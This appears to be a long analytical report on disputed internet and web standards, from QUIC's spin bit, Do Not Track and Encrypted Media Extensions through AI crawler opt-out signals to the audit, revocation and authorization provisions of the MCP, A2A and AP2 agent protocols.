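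In May 2016, the people who brought QUIC to the IETF proposed splitting its design, which they called "pretty monolithic", into separate parts (*BoF on QUIC proposed for Berlin*). Around 400 people came to the session in Berlin that July, according to IETF Journal's *IETF Ornithology* (2016), and a working group followed. Under the terms in the IETF slides for the session, the group would need consensus to keep Google's existing mechanisms as well as to change them, and it did not have to remain compatible with the software Google was running.

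Google thus gave up more control than Anthropic did with MCP, whose maintainers kept control of technical decisions when the protocol moved to a foundation. The IETF working group used its control over QUIC to replace Google's own method for setting up encryption with TLS 1.3, as its charter required by default. It also separated the general transport from the rules for carrying web requests, which became HTTP/3, and hid more of the header, encrypting even the packet numbers.

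The group was supposed to deliver the standard in November 2018, but around ten teams were still testing their implementations against one another that month. One of the chairs observed that meeting the deadline "seems unlikely", and the group moved the date to July 2019. RFC 9000 appeared on 27 May 2021, according to the history of IETF's *QUIC* (2021). That was 1,784 days after Google's submission, about 50% longer than the IETF's median for 2020. Some of this time went into deployment tests that the group considered essential. Google's users still had the protocol during the delay because Google could run its own version. A similar delay would be harder on a bank waiting for an agent protocol to add revocation.

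### One optional bit for measuring delay

QUIC created a problem for network operators by hiding packet numbers and acknowledgments. With TCP, operators could use these to estimate a connection's round-trip time, which is how long it takes for a packet to reach the other end and an answer to return. This helped them work out which network was causing a slow connection. APNIC's *Explicit passive measurability and the QUIC Spin Bit* (2018) recounts that, at a meeting in Paris in June 2017, supporters of measurement proposed leaving a single bit visible.

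The bit became known as the spin bit. The client starts by sending packets with the bit set to 0, and the server copies the value it receives. When a 0 comes back, the client switches to 1, and when a 1 comes back, it switches to 0. If a round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the bit flips about every 40 milliseconds, and anyone on the path can time the flips without decrypting anything.

The spin bit's supporters included researchers at ETH Zurich, network operators and equipment makers. Their IETF draft, *The Addition of a Spin Bit to the QUIC Transport Protocol*, called the privacy risk negligible. Opponents worried that delay measurements could help an observer estimate a user's location or detect that the user was connecting through a privacy service. They also feared that operators would give worse service to connections that didn't use the bit, and that network equipment would come to depend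 on it, making it hard to change later, an effect engineers call ossification. The argument filled several hundred emails and hours of meetings (HTTP/3 Explained's *Spin Bit*).

The group first adopted the bit as an experiment, at the same London meeting in March 2018 where the TLS group turned down the banks' draft (*Moving text on spinbit into transport*, a 2019 discussion, recalls the sequence). Before the next big debate, in Bangkok that November, the chairs broke the dispute into smaller questions. Eggert (2018), in *Structuring the BKK spin bit discussion*, also asked companies with large deployments to state whether they would actually use the bit. The results of the hums come from IETF's *QUIC Working Group Minutes* (2018):

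| Question | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only the version with one bit? | Strong | None |
| Does the bit do its job? | Strong | None |
| Must it be possible not to spin? | Strong | None |
| Do people understand the privacy, security and ossification issues? | Strong | Weak |
| Include the bit in the specification? | Strong | Medium to strong |
| Leave out any negotiation between the two ends? | Strong | None |

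One chair put support for including the bit at about 65%, and the other declared rough consensus. Resnick's standard is whether a group has dealt with the objections, and this group had dealt with most of them. Anyone could turn the bit off, and a share of users who supported it would turn it off at random so that an observer could not single out people with something to hide. Ossification was harder to deal with, and at least one participant hummed against the bit because nobody had shown that the design would avoid it.

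IETF's *QUIC*, the finished standard, makes the bit optional. Either end can disable it alone, and software must let administrators do so. Even ends that use it must disable it on at least one in 16 connections or network paths. Since the two ends choose independently, the signal disappears on

1 − (15/16)² ≈ 12%

of them, or about one in eight. The TLS extension would have revealed the contents of messages to a listener whom the client might not know. The spin bit reveals one fact about timing to everybody on the path, and each end can refuse.

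The companies largely did what they had announced in Bangkok. Chrome's and Firefox's representatives had declined to use the bit, Fastly had no current plans for it, and LiteSpeed, which makes web server software, had promised to implement it. Kunze, Sander and Wehrle contacted more than 200 million web domains for *Does It Spin?* (2023) and found the bit in use on about 10% of those that supported QUIC. Cloudflare and Google together handled more than three-quarters of the QUIC connections to .com, .net and .org sites. None of Cloudflare's connections used the bit, and only 0.1% of Google's did. More than 80% of the connections that used the bit were to servers running LiteSpeed's software.

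The measurements were often poor as well. Kunze and colleagues compared them with the estimates inside their own QUIC software. The spin bit gave accurate results on 30.5% of the connections that used it but greatly overestimated the delay on another 51.7%, partly because the measured time includes any pause while the server prepares its answer. *PEMI* (2026), a design for equipment that speeds up QUIC traffic, therefore infers delay mainly from the timing of bursts of packets and uses the spin bit only for occasional corrections. *Host-to-Network Flow Measurements* (Cociglio, 2023) describes further bits for measuring delay and loss, but it is an informational RFC, so implementers don't have to follow it.

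The compromise protected users who did not want to be measured, and for the same reason it gave network operators much less than they had asked for. The company that runs the server bears the small burden and risk of spinning the bit, while the networks in between get most of the benefit. An optional audit record in an agent protocol could fail in the same way. A payment company that expects disputes would probably keep the record, but the hotel agent's operator could leave it out because it might expose the operator's mistakes.

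## Case histories of disputed web standards: Do Not Track, encrypted media and AI crawler rules

Supporting QUIC's spin bit required very little of the companies that run web servers, but most of them left it off. Other proposals have required more. Do Not Track would have deprived advertising companies of data. Critics of Encrypted Media Extensions wanted software makers to give up legal powers they could use against people who examine their products. The IETF's unfinished rules for AI crawlers concern material that AI companies would like to use freely.

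### Do Not Track

A browser with Do Not Track switched on added one line, `DNT: 1`, to each request it sent. The line did not block anything, so to honor it, an advertising company had to change what it did with the user's data inside its own systems, where the user could not see.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, supported the idea of Do Not Track in December 2010, and Mozilla added the setting to Firefox a few months later. In September 2011 the W3C set up a working group of browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates. The following February, the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry coalition, promised at a White House event to respect a browser setting of this kind. By then the group had working code and a public promise from the companies that would have to comply, but it still had to settle what the signal meant.

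Agreeing on a definition of "tracking" took years, because the definition determined how much honoring Do Not Track would cost companies. Advertising companies were willing to stop choosing ads by a person's browsing history, but they wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted to limit collection itself, since an outsider can't check how a company uses data it already holds. Both sides mostly exempted the site the user had chosen to visit, which favored companies with popular sites over advertising networks that had none. The main advertising coalition had left by the time the W3C text defined tracking as collecting data on a user's activity across different contexts, and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from.

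Microsoft had made the dispute worse in May 2012 by announcing that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default signal did not show what the user wanted. They had a point, because the group had agreed that the signal should express a deliberate choice, but users had not chosen to be tracked either. The industry had probably made its promise expecting that few people would find the setting. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification and a co-founder of the Apache web server project, wrote a change to Apache that discarded the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10, but Apache's developers later reversed it.

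In July 2013 the group's chairs rejected a proposal from the advertising industry. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped design Do Not Track, resigned at the end of the month over the lack of progress, and one of the chairs left in August to join a government panel. The Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew in September, and the group continued without much of the industry whose cooperation it needed. Yahoo stopped honoring the signal in 2014, and Microsoft dropped its default in 2015. When the W3C closed the group in January 2019, it published the specification as a note rather than a standard, citing insufficient deployment. Apple soon removed the setting from Safari, partly because trackers could use it to help tell one browser from another.

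The specification offered a little auditability, since a server could answer with the code `D` to indicate that it was disregarding the request. A 2013 California law also required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but let them ignore it. Users could learn that a company had refused their request, but they had no way to change its decision.

### Global Privacy Control and California law

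A group of researchers, browser makers, publishers and nonprofits launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in October 2020. The signal, a line reading `Sec-GPC: 1`, is technically almost the same as Do Not Track and differs mainly in its legal backing. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents stop businesses from selling their personal information, and the state's regulations treat a browser signal as a valid way to use that right. The law also defines which sales and transfers the signal stops, so no working group had to define tracking first.

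California has enforced the rule several times. The penalties below also cover other violations.

| Company | Date | Penalty | What went wrong with opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | Went on selling data after receiving the signal |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Went on sharing data with advertisers after readers opted out |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Did not act on the signal |
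| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Applied the signal to one device, even for users who were logged in |

Investigators can check this kind of compliance from outside by switching on the signal, loading a page and seeing whether the browser still sends data to advertisers. The Disney case concerned how widely a withdrawal of consent must apply. A person who opts out on a laptop expects the company to stop selling data from their television too, just as a user who cancels a hotel booking expects every service to refuse the payment.

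Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to show visitors whether they have processed the signal. A law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer the setting from 1 January 2027, so users will no longer need to find an extension or switch browsers. About a dozen states now require businesses to honor such signals, although GPC is still a W3C draft.

Legal force hasn't brought full compliance with Global Privacy Control (GPC). In September 2025 regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly wrote to businesses that appeared to be ignoring the signal. GPC is also narrower than what privacy advocates had sought from Do Not Track, because a company can usually still collect data on its own site and use it there.

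### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) let a web page play films protected by digital rights management (DRM), software that restricts copying. When a browser encounters an encrypted film, the page asks a component called a content decryption module to prepare a license request. The page forwards the request to a license server, which returns a license containing the key. The page then passes the license to the module, which decrypts the film. Some modules also display it, so the rest of the browser never holds an unprotected copy. EME standardizes the messages between the page and the module, but the module's maker, usually Google, Microsoft or Apple, decides how the module works internally.

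The module's makers keep its workings secret, and Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act helps them by forbidding people to bypass this kind of protection, sometimes even when nobody infringes a copyright. A researcher who looked for security flaws in a module could therefore face a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit that had joined the W3C to oppose EME, thought this unacceptable for software on hundreds of millions of computers. Users depended on the module's maker to find and disclose any flaw that exposed them to attack.

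EFF proposed a covenant in which W3C members would promise not to use section 1201 or similar foreign laws against people who bypassed the protection for lawful purposes, such as finding security flaws or adapting a film for disabled viewers. Members could still sue over copyright infringement. EFF modeled the idea on the W3C's patent policy, under which companies that help write a standard agree to license the patents it needs without charge. The W3C instead worked on voluntary guidelines for how companies should treat researchers who report flaws. EFF objected that these would still let companies decide which disclosures were acceptable.

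Tim Berners-Lee, then the W3C's director, defended EME in February 2017. He argued that the W3C could not stop DRM by refusing to standardize it, because film companies would rely on separate apps or browser plug-ins, which can collect more data about viewers. With EME, the browser can isolate the decryption module from the rest of the computer, and the specification restricts how the module may identify a user. Berners-Lee agreed that the copyright law needed reform but said that was a job for legislators. His case for EME over the plug-ins it replaced is strong, and since the major browsers had already implemented EME, a refusal to standardize it would have changed little.

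It is a weaker argument against the covenant because Google, Microsoft and Apple were all W3C members, so a promise from members would have covered the most important modules. But participants had accepted the patent policy before they started work, whereas EFF was asking for the covenant after companies had built their products. Those companies could have refused and kept EME as it was.

Several members filed formal objections. The W3C did not yet use councils to decide objections, so Berners-Lee ruled on them and in July 2017 approved EME without the covenant. EFF appealed and gathered enough support to force a vote of the membership, the first such appeal in the W3C's history. Of the 185 members that voted, 108 (58.4%) supported publication, 57 (30.8%) opposed it and 20 (10.8%) abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

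Researchers have done some inspection without the covenant. In 2016, researchers reported that they could capture decrypted films from Chrome, and in 2019 another researcher broke the weakest version of Google's module. US officials also granted an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015 and widened it in 2018. However, the exemption needs renewal every three years and does not cover distributing tools for bypassing protection. The harm EFF predicted is hard to measure because nobody can count the studies that researchers avoided for fear of a lawsuit.

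No one had to enforce EME, because film studios required copy protection, streaming services wanted the films, and browser makers wanted the streaming services. The people who wanted to inspect the module had no comparable leverage. The bank's engineer could be in the same position if a license or a copyright law kept them from testing whether an agent's audit software recorded payments correctly.

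### What a publisher can tell an AI crawler

For three decades, websites have used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. Its rules cover which pages a crawler may visit, but not how the pages may be used afterward. A publisher may want a search engine to list an article but not want an AI company to train a model on it, and the same crawler may collect pages for both purposes.

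According to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group on 7 January 2025 to give publishers a way to make this distinction, with both specifications due that August. The group missed that deadline. In November 2025, after a last call within the group had failed, a session summary from the IETF (2025) described the group as "back to square one".

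*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), the group's August draft, defines two categories. `train-ai` covers using material to modify a model that generates content. `search` covers services that direct people to the original page. The `search` category allows short excerpts that help users judge a result's relevance, but not generated summaries.

Suppose a newspaper publishes

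`train-ai=n, search=y`

Under this statement, a search engine may list the articles and even train a model on them, provided it uses the model only for search. AI companies can also see from it that the newspaper does not want its articles in a chatbot's training data. If another statement attached to an article conflicts with this one, the more restrictive preference applies, although a license agreement can override both.

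The AIPREF draft has no category for a chatbot fetching an article to answer a user's question, so a newspaper cannot use it to say whether this is allowed. In IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), publishers' advocates called such a category critically necessary. They cited data showing that such retrieval was replacing search traffic and reducing visits to small publishers. They also complained of "Frankenstein recipes", in which a system blends several sources and may credit the wrong one. Another participant replied that controlling how people use information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. EDRLab, which develops technology for digital publishing, published one attendee's complaint that the group had spent so much time on search and set aside this question, which the attendee considered more important.

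The dispute resembles the one over tracking. In April a majority in the room favored a broad definition of training covering all kinds of AI models, partly because a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate text. The August draft is narrower again, but it addresses part of that worry by referring to what a model "is used" for rather than what its maker designed it for.

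### Why the group left out enforcement

The draft vocabulary leaves compliance to the recipient. It does not determine when a crawler's operator should follow a preference, and its security section states that "preferences are not a security mechanism." This is partly because copyright law differs between countries and, as one participant pointed out in April, the IETF has no mandate to dictate how contracts work. According to an IETF summary, the chairs compare the signal to robots.txt, which also has no technical enforcement.

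Some participants also think that ignoring a preference can be right. A library may need to archive a page, and a disabled reader may need software to simplify it. Several people in the April meetings wanted the draft to mention such uses, because cautious universities and libraries might otherwise treat every preference as a prohibition. Others objected that a list of exceptions would amount to setting policy.

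Even a group that wanted enforcement would have trouble testing compliance. In the November 2025 minutes from the IETF, Thomson asked how anyone would tell whether a company had respected a preference. Compliance with robots.txt is simple to test because a site can check its log to see whether a crawler requested a page. Another participant suggested checking whether the material turned up in an AI system's output, but Thomson thought this would work only in very specific circumstances. A document from the RFC Editor describes the related problem that a crawler reads the preference when it collects the page, but the operator may use the data for several purposes later. California's investigators could catch Sephora by watching a browser, whereas a publisher would need evidence from inside the AI company.

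### Four companies adopt their own signal

On 30 October 2026, before the working group had finished, Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed a shortcut. Kelley works for Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced that they would support it. A site adds a group of ordinary robots.txt rules under a special name:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
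Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines opt the whole site out of AI training, except for the press kit. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) takes them from Kelley's draft. Publishers no longer have to add the name of each new crawler. But an existing rule for all crawlers does not count, so a site with no rule under the new name has expressed no preference. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were not yet honoring the signal when Sasson wrote on 1 November.

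The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026), a former IETF chair, expects this may not matter once the largest companies deploy it, which all four have promised to do by 2027. Cooper also notes that the signal has no matching option for search, although the companies that dominate web search support the signal, and that it does not cover AI use of pages after training.

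The companies already differ on what the signal means. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the company's commitment voluntary and limits it to training foundational generative models. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google will also use the signal to keep pages out of the material its Gemini models consult when they answer. On 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating two older page tags as an AI opt-out, so publishers who rely on those tags will lose their protection unless they switch to the new signal.

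As of early November, the working group had nearly agreed on training and provisionally agreed on most of its search definition, according to Cooper. Its members were still arguing about other AI uses, and the revised deadline of August 2026 had passed.

### How a bot proves its identity

A preference is less useful if a site can't tell who is reading it. Crawlers normally identify themselves by a name in each request, which any program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a separate IETF working group, is developing a signature that is much harder to fake. In the design under discussion:

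1. The bot's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. The bot uses the private key to sign each request. The signature covers at least the name of the site it is visiting, and has an expiry time.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the request came from someone who holds that operator's private key.

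This proves little beyond which operator sent the request. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter covers AI agents that visit websites for people, but excludes identifying the user, describing a bot's purpose and rating its reputation. It also excludes connections between agents, so it would not cover the hotel sub-agent's A2A messages. A hotel that took a booking through its ordinary website could show which company's agent had made it, but would need other evidence that the user had agreed. The hotel could block a misbehaving operator at once, but this would also block the operator's other customers.

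The charter set deadlines of April 2026 for the technical specifications and August 2026 for operational guidance. In early September the group was still active, and the charter page still listed all three milestones.

### EFF's criticism and the replies

EFF opposes parts of both efforts. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Noble (2026) accuses publishers and technology companies of trying to write their business models into internet standards. Noble argues that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries, and that together with signed requests they would let website operators block lawful uses such as journalism, archiving and research. Sites could also admit only approved bots and charge for approval. EFF accepts that aggressive bots can overload a website, and supports the part of Web Bot Auth's work that addresses them.

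The criticism of Web Bot Auth is the more persuasive part. According to slides in the IETF's records of the group's meetings, sites would block their "opponents", as when a retailer shuts out a competitor or a government shuts out a watchdog. Sites can already block bots they dislike, but they often have to guess who is behind a request. Reliable identification makes mistakes less likely, but it also makes it easier to exclude a particular critic.

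Publishers can't technically enforce AI Preferences, because a crawler's operator can ignore the signal. EFF's concern becomes serious where a law makes the signal binding. According to Cooper, the companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including most of the largest American and European model makers, have committed to follow machine-readable preferences. A research archive could be treated like an AI company if a future rule doesn't distinguish between them.

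Publishers reply that voluntary signals have not protected them. When Cloudflare offered a more detailed version of robots.txt, publishers still wanted something stronger than an honor system, according to Digiday's *Cloudflare updates robots.txt for the AI era*. In September 2026, more than 300 media representatives lobbied Congress for the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require anyone who accesses a website by automated means to identify themselves and their purpose. *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026) calls the publishers' grievance legitimate but objects that the bill would hamper investigative reporters, who also use crawlers. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, used one to investigate stock trading by federal officials. EFF also opposes the bill, as *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots* (Daly and Noble, 2026)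 explains.

Web Bot Auth's charter answers part of EFF's objection by requiring the group to address how its work affects the openness of the web. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a proposal before the IETF, goes further. It warns that identifying each bot could harm the open web, and suggests letting bots authenticate without revealing who runs them. This would protect a journalist who runs a crawler, but would also make it harder for a publisher to find out who had taken its articles.

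### Whether a signal needs an enforcing party

These cases partly support the claim that a signal agreed by consensus can be ignored if no one enforces it. Do Not Track is an imperfect example because the W3C group never reached a consensus that included the companies it needed. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is better evidence because it uses nearly the same technology and gained legal force before it became a standard, so the law probably made most of the difference. But California also supplied the definition that the W3C group had argued over, and a clear definition might have helped Do Not Track even without penalties.

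Robots.txt is the main counterexample. Large search engines generally followed it for decades though nothing compelled them to, presumably because they needed websites to cooperate and the websites wanted visitors. AI companies have less to offer in return when their products answer a question without sending anyone to the source. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that robots.txt gave limited protection against crawlers that ignored it. Blocking tools run by the intermediaries that handle a site's traffic gave stronger protection, but few sites used them.

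Cloudflare, one of those intermediaries, now enforces sites' preferences about AI training. Under the policy in its *Say it once*, when a site disallows training, Cloudflare blocks bots that collect pages for both search and training unless their operators meet certain conditions. One condition is that the bot must respect a no-training preference in robots.txt. An operator that refuses can lose access to many websites at once, which is a stronger incentive to comply than anything in the IETF draft.

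Cloudflare can block a crawler, but it can't see what the operator of an admitted crawler does with the pages, so it still has to rely on the operator's word about training. The arrangement also gives one company considerable influence over who can crawl the web, and a researcher whom Cloudflare blocks by mistake can't appeal to the IETF.

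## What the agent specifications say about audit and revocation

Cloudflare has to take a crawler operator's word about training because it has no record of what happens after the crawl. Agent protocols are new enough that their designers can require such records from the start. So far, MCP and A2A have few binding rules on records or revocation. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created for purchases by agents, requires signed evidence at almost every step of a payment, but it has no message that lets a user withdraw an approval.

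### How MCP acquired authorization

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the version of 28 July 2026 as MCP's fifth. The first, from November 2024, had no rules for authorization. According to Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026), that version's designers had in mind one application talking to a local server. Once companies began to offer MCP servers over the internet, those servers needed a way to check who was calling.

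The second version, of 26 March 2025, added optional authorization based on OAuth. It treated the MCP server as its own authorization server, so a company that offered a tool also had to run logins and issue tokens. Aaron Parecki, an editor of the OAuth 2.1 draft, objected on 3 April, arguing that an MCP server should only check tokens and leave issuing them to the company's existing login system. Descope (2025), which sells login systems, published a critique of the next draft on 11 April and has since updated it to mark which of its recommendations the specification now requires.

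The version of 18 June 2025 separated the two roles. It also required clients to request a token for a specific MCP server, and servers to refuse tokens not meant for them. *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* calls these "audience-bound" tokens. A malicious weather tool that receives a user's token can't use it at the user's payment company.

The repair came eleven weeks after Parecki's post, while the IETF took over twelve years from Hammer's resignation to recommend binding OAuth tokens to their senders. MCP's designers could move this quickly because the OAuth working group had already spent years agreeing on the parts they needed. RFC 8707, from 2020, lets a client name the server a token is for, and RFC 9728, from April 2025, lets a server announce which authorization server it trusts.

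A check that became mandatory in July 2026 has a similar history. It defends against a mix-up attack, which exploits a client that uses several login services. Suppose the hotel sub-agent uses an honest service and a malicious one. The honest service returns a one-time code, which the sub-agent has to exchange for a token. The malicious service tricks the sub-agent into sending it the code, as if it had issued the code itself, and may then be able to obtain the honest service's token. To prevent this, each service puts its name in the response, and the client discards the code if that name differs from the one it recorded at the start.

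Researchers described the mix-up attack in 2016, and the IETF published the remedy as RFC 9207 in 2022. The remedy became proposal SEP-2468 in MCP. The maintainers locked it into a release candidate on 21 May 2026 and published the final version ten weeks later. They wanted it because one MCP client typically connects to many servers, which makes mix-ups more likely (Model Context Protocol (2026)). The protection is still incomplete. Clients MUST check the login service's name if it is present, but the rule for login services is only that they SHOULD include it. If the name is missing and the service never promised to send one, the client goes ahead. The maintainers expect to change that SHOULD to a MUST in a later version.

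### What MCP requires of tokens

Authorization remains OPTIONAL in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). An HTTP server that supports it SHOULD follow the published rules, while a program on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its surroundings instead. For those that follow the rules, the main ones are strict:

- The client MUST send its token with every request.
- The server MUST check that the token names it as the intended recipient, and MUST NOT accept or pass on any other token.
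- The server MUST refuse an invalid or expired token.

A server can refuse a revoked token only if it knows the token has been revoked. MCP's authorization rules build on ten other specifications, but these don't include RFC 7009, which lets a client revoke a token, or RFC 7662, which lets a service check whether a token is still valid. An authorization server may support both anyway. But a payment tool that checks only a token's signature, recipient, scope and expiry date can comply with MCP and still accept a revoked token from the hotel sub-agent. Short token lifetimes would limit the damage. The security rules of June 2025 recommended them with a SHOULD but didn't specify a length.

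The rules on scopes could make it harder to cancel one booking and keep another. When a token lacks permission for some action, the client SHOULD request a new token. To avoid losing earlier permissions, it asks for the old scopes and the new ones together. This saves the user from approving the same thing repeatedly, but each new token can be broader than the last. If one agent booked both the flight and the hotel through the same payment server, a single token might cover both, and revoking it would stop both. Binding each token to one server helps only if the two bookings use different servers.

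Companies have another option, which a private traveler without an employer lacks. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension that Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* dates to 18 June 2026, an employer's identity provider grants access to approved MCP servers. The employer could presumably also withdraw access in that one place, but tokens already in use would still work until they expired or the server checked them.

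### What an MCP payment request leaves behind

In the July 2026 version, the hotel sub-agent's request to the payment tool might look like this, in simplified form:

```
Authorization:  Bearer (the sub-agent's token)
Mcp-Method:     tools/call
Mcp-Name:       pay

arguments:      payee "Hotel Lisboa", amount 400, currency EUR
clientInfo:     hotel-agent 2.1
traceparent:    (a trace number and a step number)
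```

If the payment company logs the request, it has a record of which token was used, who was paid, and how much. The client's name is weak evidence, because a client SHOULD send one but can send any name. Nothing in the request shows that the user approved this hotel.

The two `Mcp` lines repeat information from the body of the message, and the server refuses the request if they don't match the body. The lines let a gateway, a machine through which a company routes its traffic, log or block every call to `pay` without reading the body. This could help the hotel agent's operator if it wanted to stop its own agent quickly.

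The trace number, which uses the W3C standard Trace Context, is the closest thing in MCP to an audit trail across companies. The first program in a chain generates a number, and each later program passes it on and adds a number for its own step. An engineer who can see all the logs can then reconstruct the sequence, from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever that server calls. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) documents the names of the trace fields as a convention, not a requirement.

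The trace has weaknesses for a bank. Each company keeps its part of the record in its own system, and any of them can drop or change the number, since nobody signs it. Operators often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. Even a complete trace shows the order of the calls but not what the user agreed to.

Removing sessions had mixed effects on these records. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) shows, message by message, that each later request in a session used to carry the session's identifier. A log could therefore group requests by session. A server could also reject a session it no longer recognized, but this was a poor way to revoke access because a client with a valid token could start another. Now a server that needs to keep information between calls returns an identifier, such as a basket number, and the model includes it in the arguments of later calls, where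 an ordinary log can record it. The maintainers also ruled that a server may question the user only while handling a client's request, so every confirmation belongs to a request.

The 2025 versions of MCP's page on tools also state that clients SHOULD log tool usage for audit purposes, and the July 2026 list of changes does not mention dropping this clause. The clause doesn't specify what a log entry contains, how long to keep it, or who may see it. In the hotel example, the client is the sub-agent, so the company running the sub-agent would keep the log, and that company has the most reason to edit it.

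### Why the maintainers left logging to others

MCP also had a feature called Logging, which let a server send the client messages about its work. The July version deprecates it. A server that still supports it MUST NOT send log messages for a request unless the client asks for them in that request. The maintainers recommend replacing it with OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source system for collecting traces and logs. The loss of Logging matters little to a bank, because it was mainly a debugging aid and the bank could never have relied on messages that the sub-agent's own client could decline to receive.

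The maintainers argue more broadly for a small core. New features can start as optional extensions and stabilize there "before, if ever, moving into the specification" (Model Context Protocol). Several software kits already passed trace numbers before the specification settled the names, so the maintainers could standardize something that worked. They also report that implementers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else (Model Context Protocol), so extra compulsory rules would add to their work. A tool that reports the weather doesn't need a tamper-proof record, and keeping one would mean storing users' locations for no good reason.

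Removing sessions took less than eight months, from the published plan in December 2025 to the final text. By comparison, the median IETF document took more than three years in 2020. Many developers had asked for sessions to be removed, and the maintainers describe the removal as a clean break that they do not intend to repeat.

These are good reasons to keep debugging logs out of the core, but they are less convincing for audit records. As with QUIC's spin bit, the companies whose cooperation matters most may have little reason to turn on an optional feature. In their 2026 roadmap, the maintainers listed audit trails among the problems companies face when deploying MCP and expected most of that work to arrive as extensions. The July list of changes does not define an audit record. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment can cross organizational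 boundaries and involve several clients and servers, where one company's logs are least likely to be enough.

### Cards, tasks and cancellation in A2A

specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists a signature among the optional fields of an A2A agent card. A signature lets a client detect whether someone has altered the card, for example to send the client's tasks to another address. The Agentic AI Foundation makes the point in a heading, "An unsigned agent card is a suggestion". But even a signed card only describes what an agent offers. It could help a bank work out which company to ask about the €400 charge, but not what that company's agent did.

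Task identifiers are more useful because both companies can file their records under the same one. Under the A2A Protocol specification, the remote agent MUST create a unique identifier for each task and return it to the client. A second identifier, for the context, can group related tasks, such as booking a hotel and an airport transfer for one trip. The agent MUST reject a message that contains task and context identifiers that don't belong together.

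Version 1.0 also lets a client list its tasks and filter them by context and status. Each task has its own identifier, so a travel agent that has to cancel part of a trip can look up what is still running and cancel only the hotel. This solves half of the problem of canceling one branch, but someone must still find and withdraw the credentials that the hotel task is using.

The cancellation request has fields for the task's identifier, routing information and free-form extras, but no field for a credential to withdraw. The operation's definition also does not require a remote agent to cancel work it has passed on to someone else. The sub-agent should report the task's new status, but a faulty or hijacked one may report it falsely. Google Cloud's reference, *Package a2a.v1*, states that a client should expect no more updates after a cancellation "if supported". The client would then receive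 no updates even if the sub-agent was still spending.

The task record may also disappear. The remote agent decides how much of a task's history to return, and may delete old contexts under a policy that it SHOULD document. One of the standard errors covers a task that has been "already completed and purged". If the bank asks the travel company about the charge three months later, the travel company could query the hotel agent and receive this error, and A2A would allow that response.

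A2A's core rules recommend logging only for system errors, which don't include a payment that goes through without the user's approval. A2A's guidance for businesses goes further, stating that clients and servers SHOULD take part in distributed tracing, the method that MCP's trace numbers also use. A copy of that guidance in Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* advises both sides to log task identifiers and trace numbers "for troubleshooting and auditing". Logging these would help the travel company match its records with the hotel agent's, if the hotel agent's operator kept records and agreed to share them.

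Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that would show the travel company more, because the remote agent returns a structured list of the steps it took. But the agent writes the list itself, and its operator decides whether to offer the extension. An operator can also reject clients that don't support an extension it requires, while a client can only request an extension or use a different agent.

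The case for leaving so much to implementers rests on A2A's aims. Its designers wanted companies to cooperate without revealing their agents' tools or plans, which competitors might copy. They also wanted to reuse businesses' existing security and monitoring practices. Requiring agents to list every step would have conflicted with the first aim and might have kept companies from adopting the protocol.

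### Signed approvals in AP2

AP2 works alongside A2A, MCP or a shopping protocol. It produces proof that a user approved a purchase, but does not move the money itself. A card network, a bank or another payment system can rely on that proof. The version described here, 0.2, dates from April 2026, according to the payments company Eco.

The proof consists of mandates, signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers the payment. The user can sign a mandate for one exact purchase. If the user will be away, they can sign an open mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs a closed one for a purchase within those limits. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a hotel booking of the second kind would go as follows:

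1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They might allow three nights at either of two hotels, for at most €400.
2. A trusted surface, such as a screen in the user's digital wallet, shows the limits to the user and signs the mandates once the user agrees. It MUST run on ordinary code, without a language model. The open mandates MUST contain the agent's public key, so that a thief who copies them can't use them.
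3. The agent chooses a hotel, which MUST return a signed description of the order, called the checkout.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. Both contain a hash of the checkout, so nobody can attach the payment to a different order.
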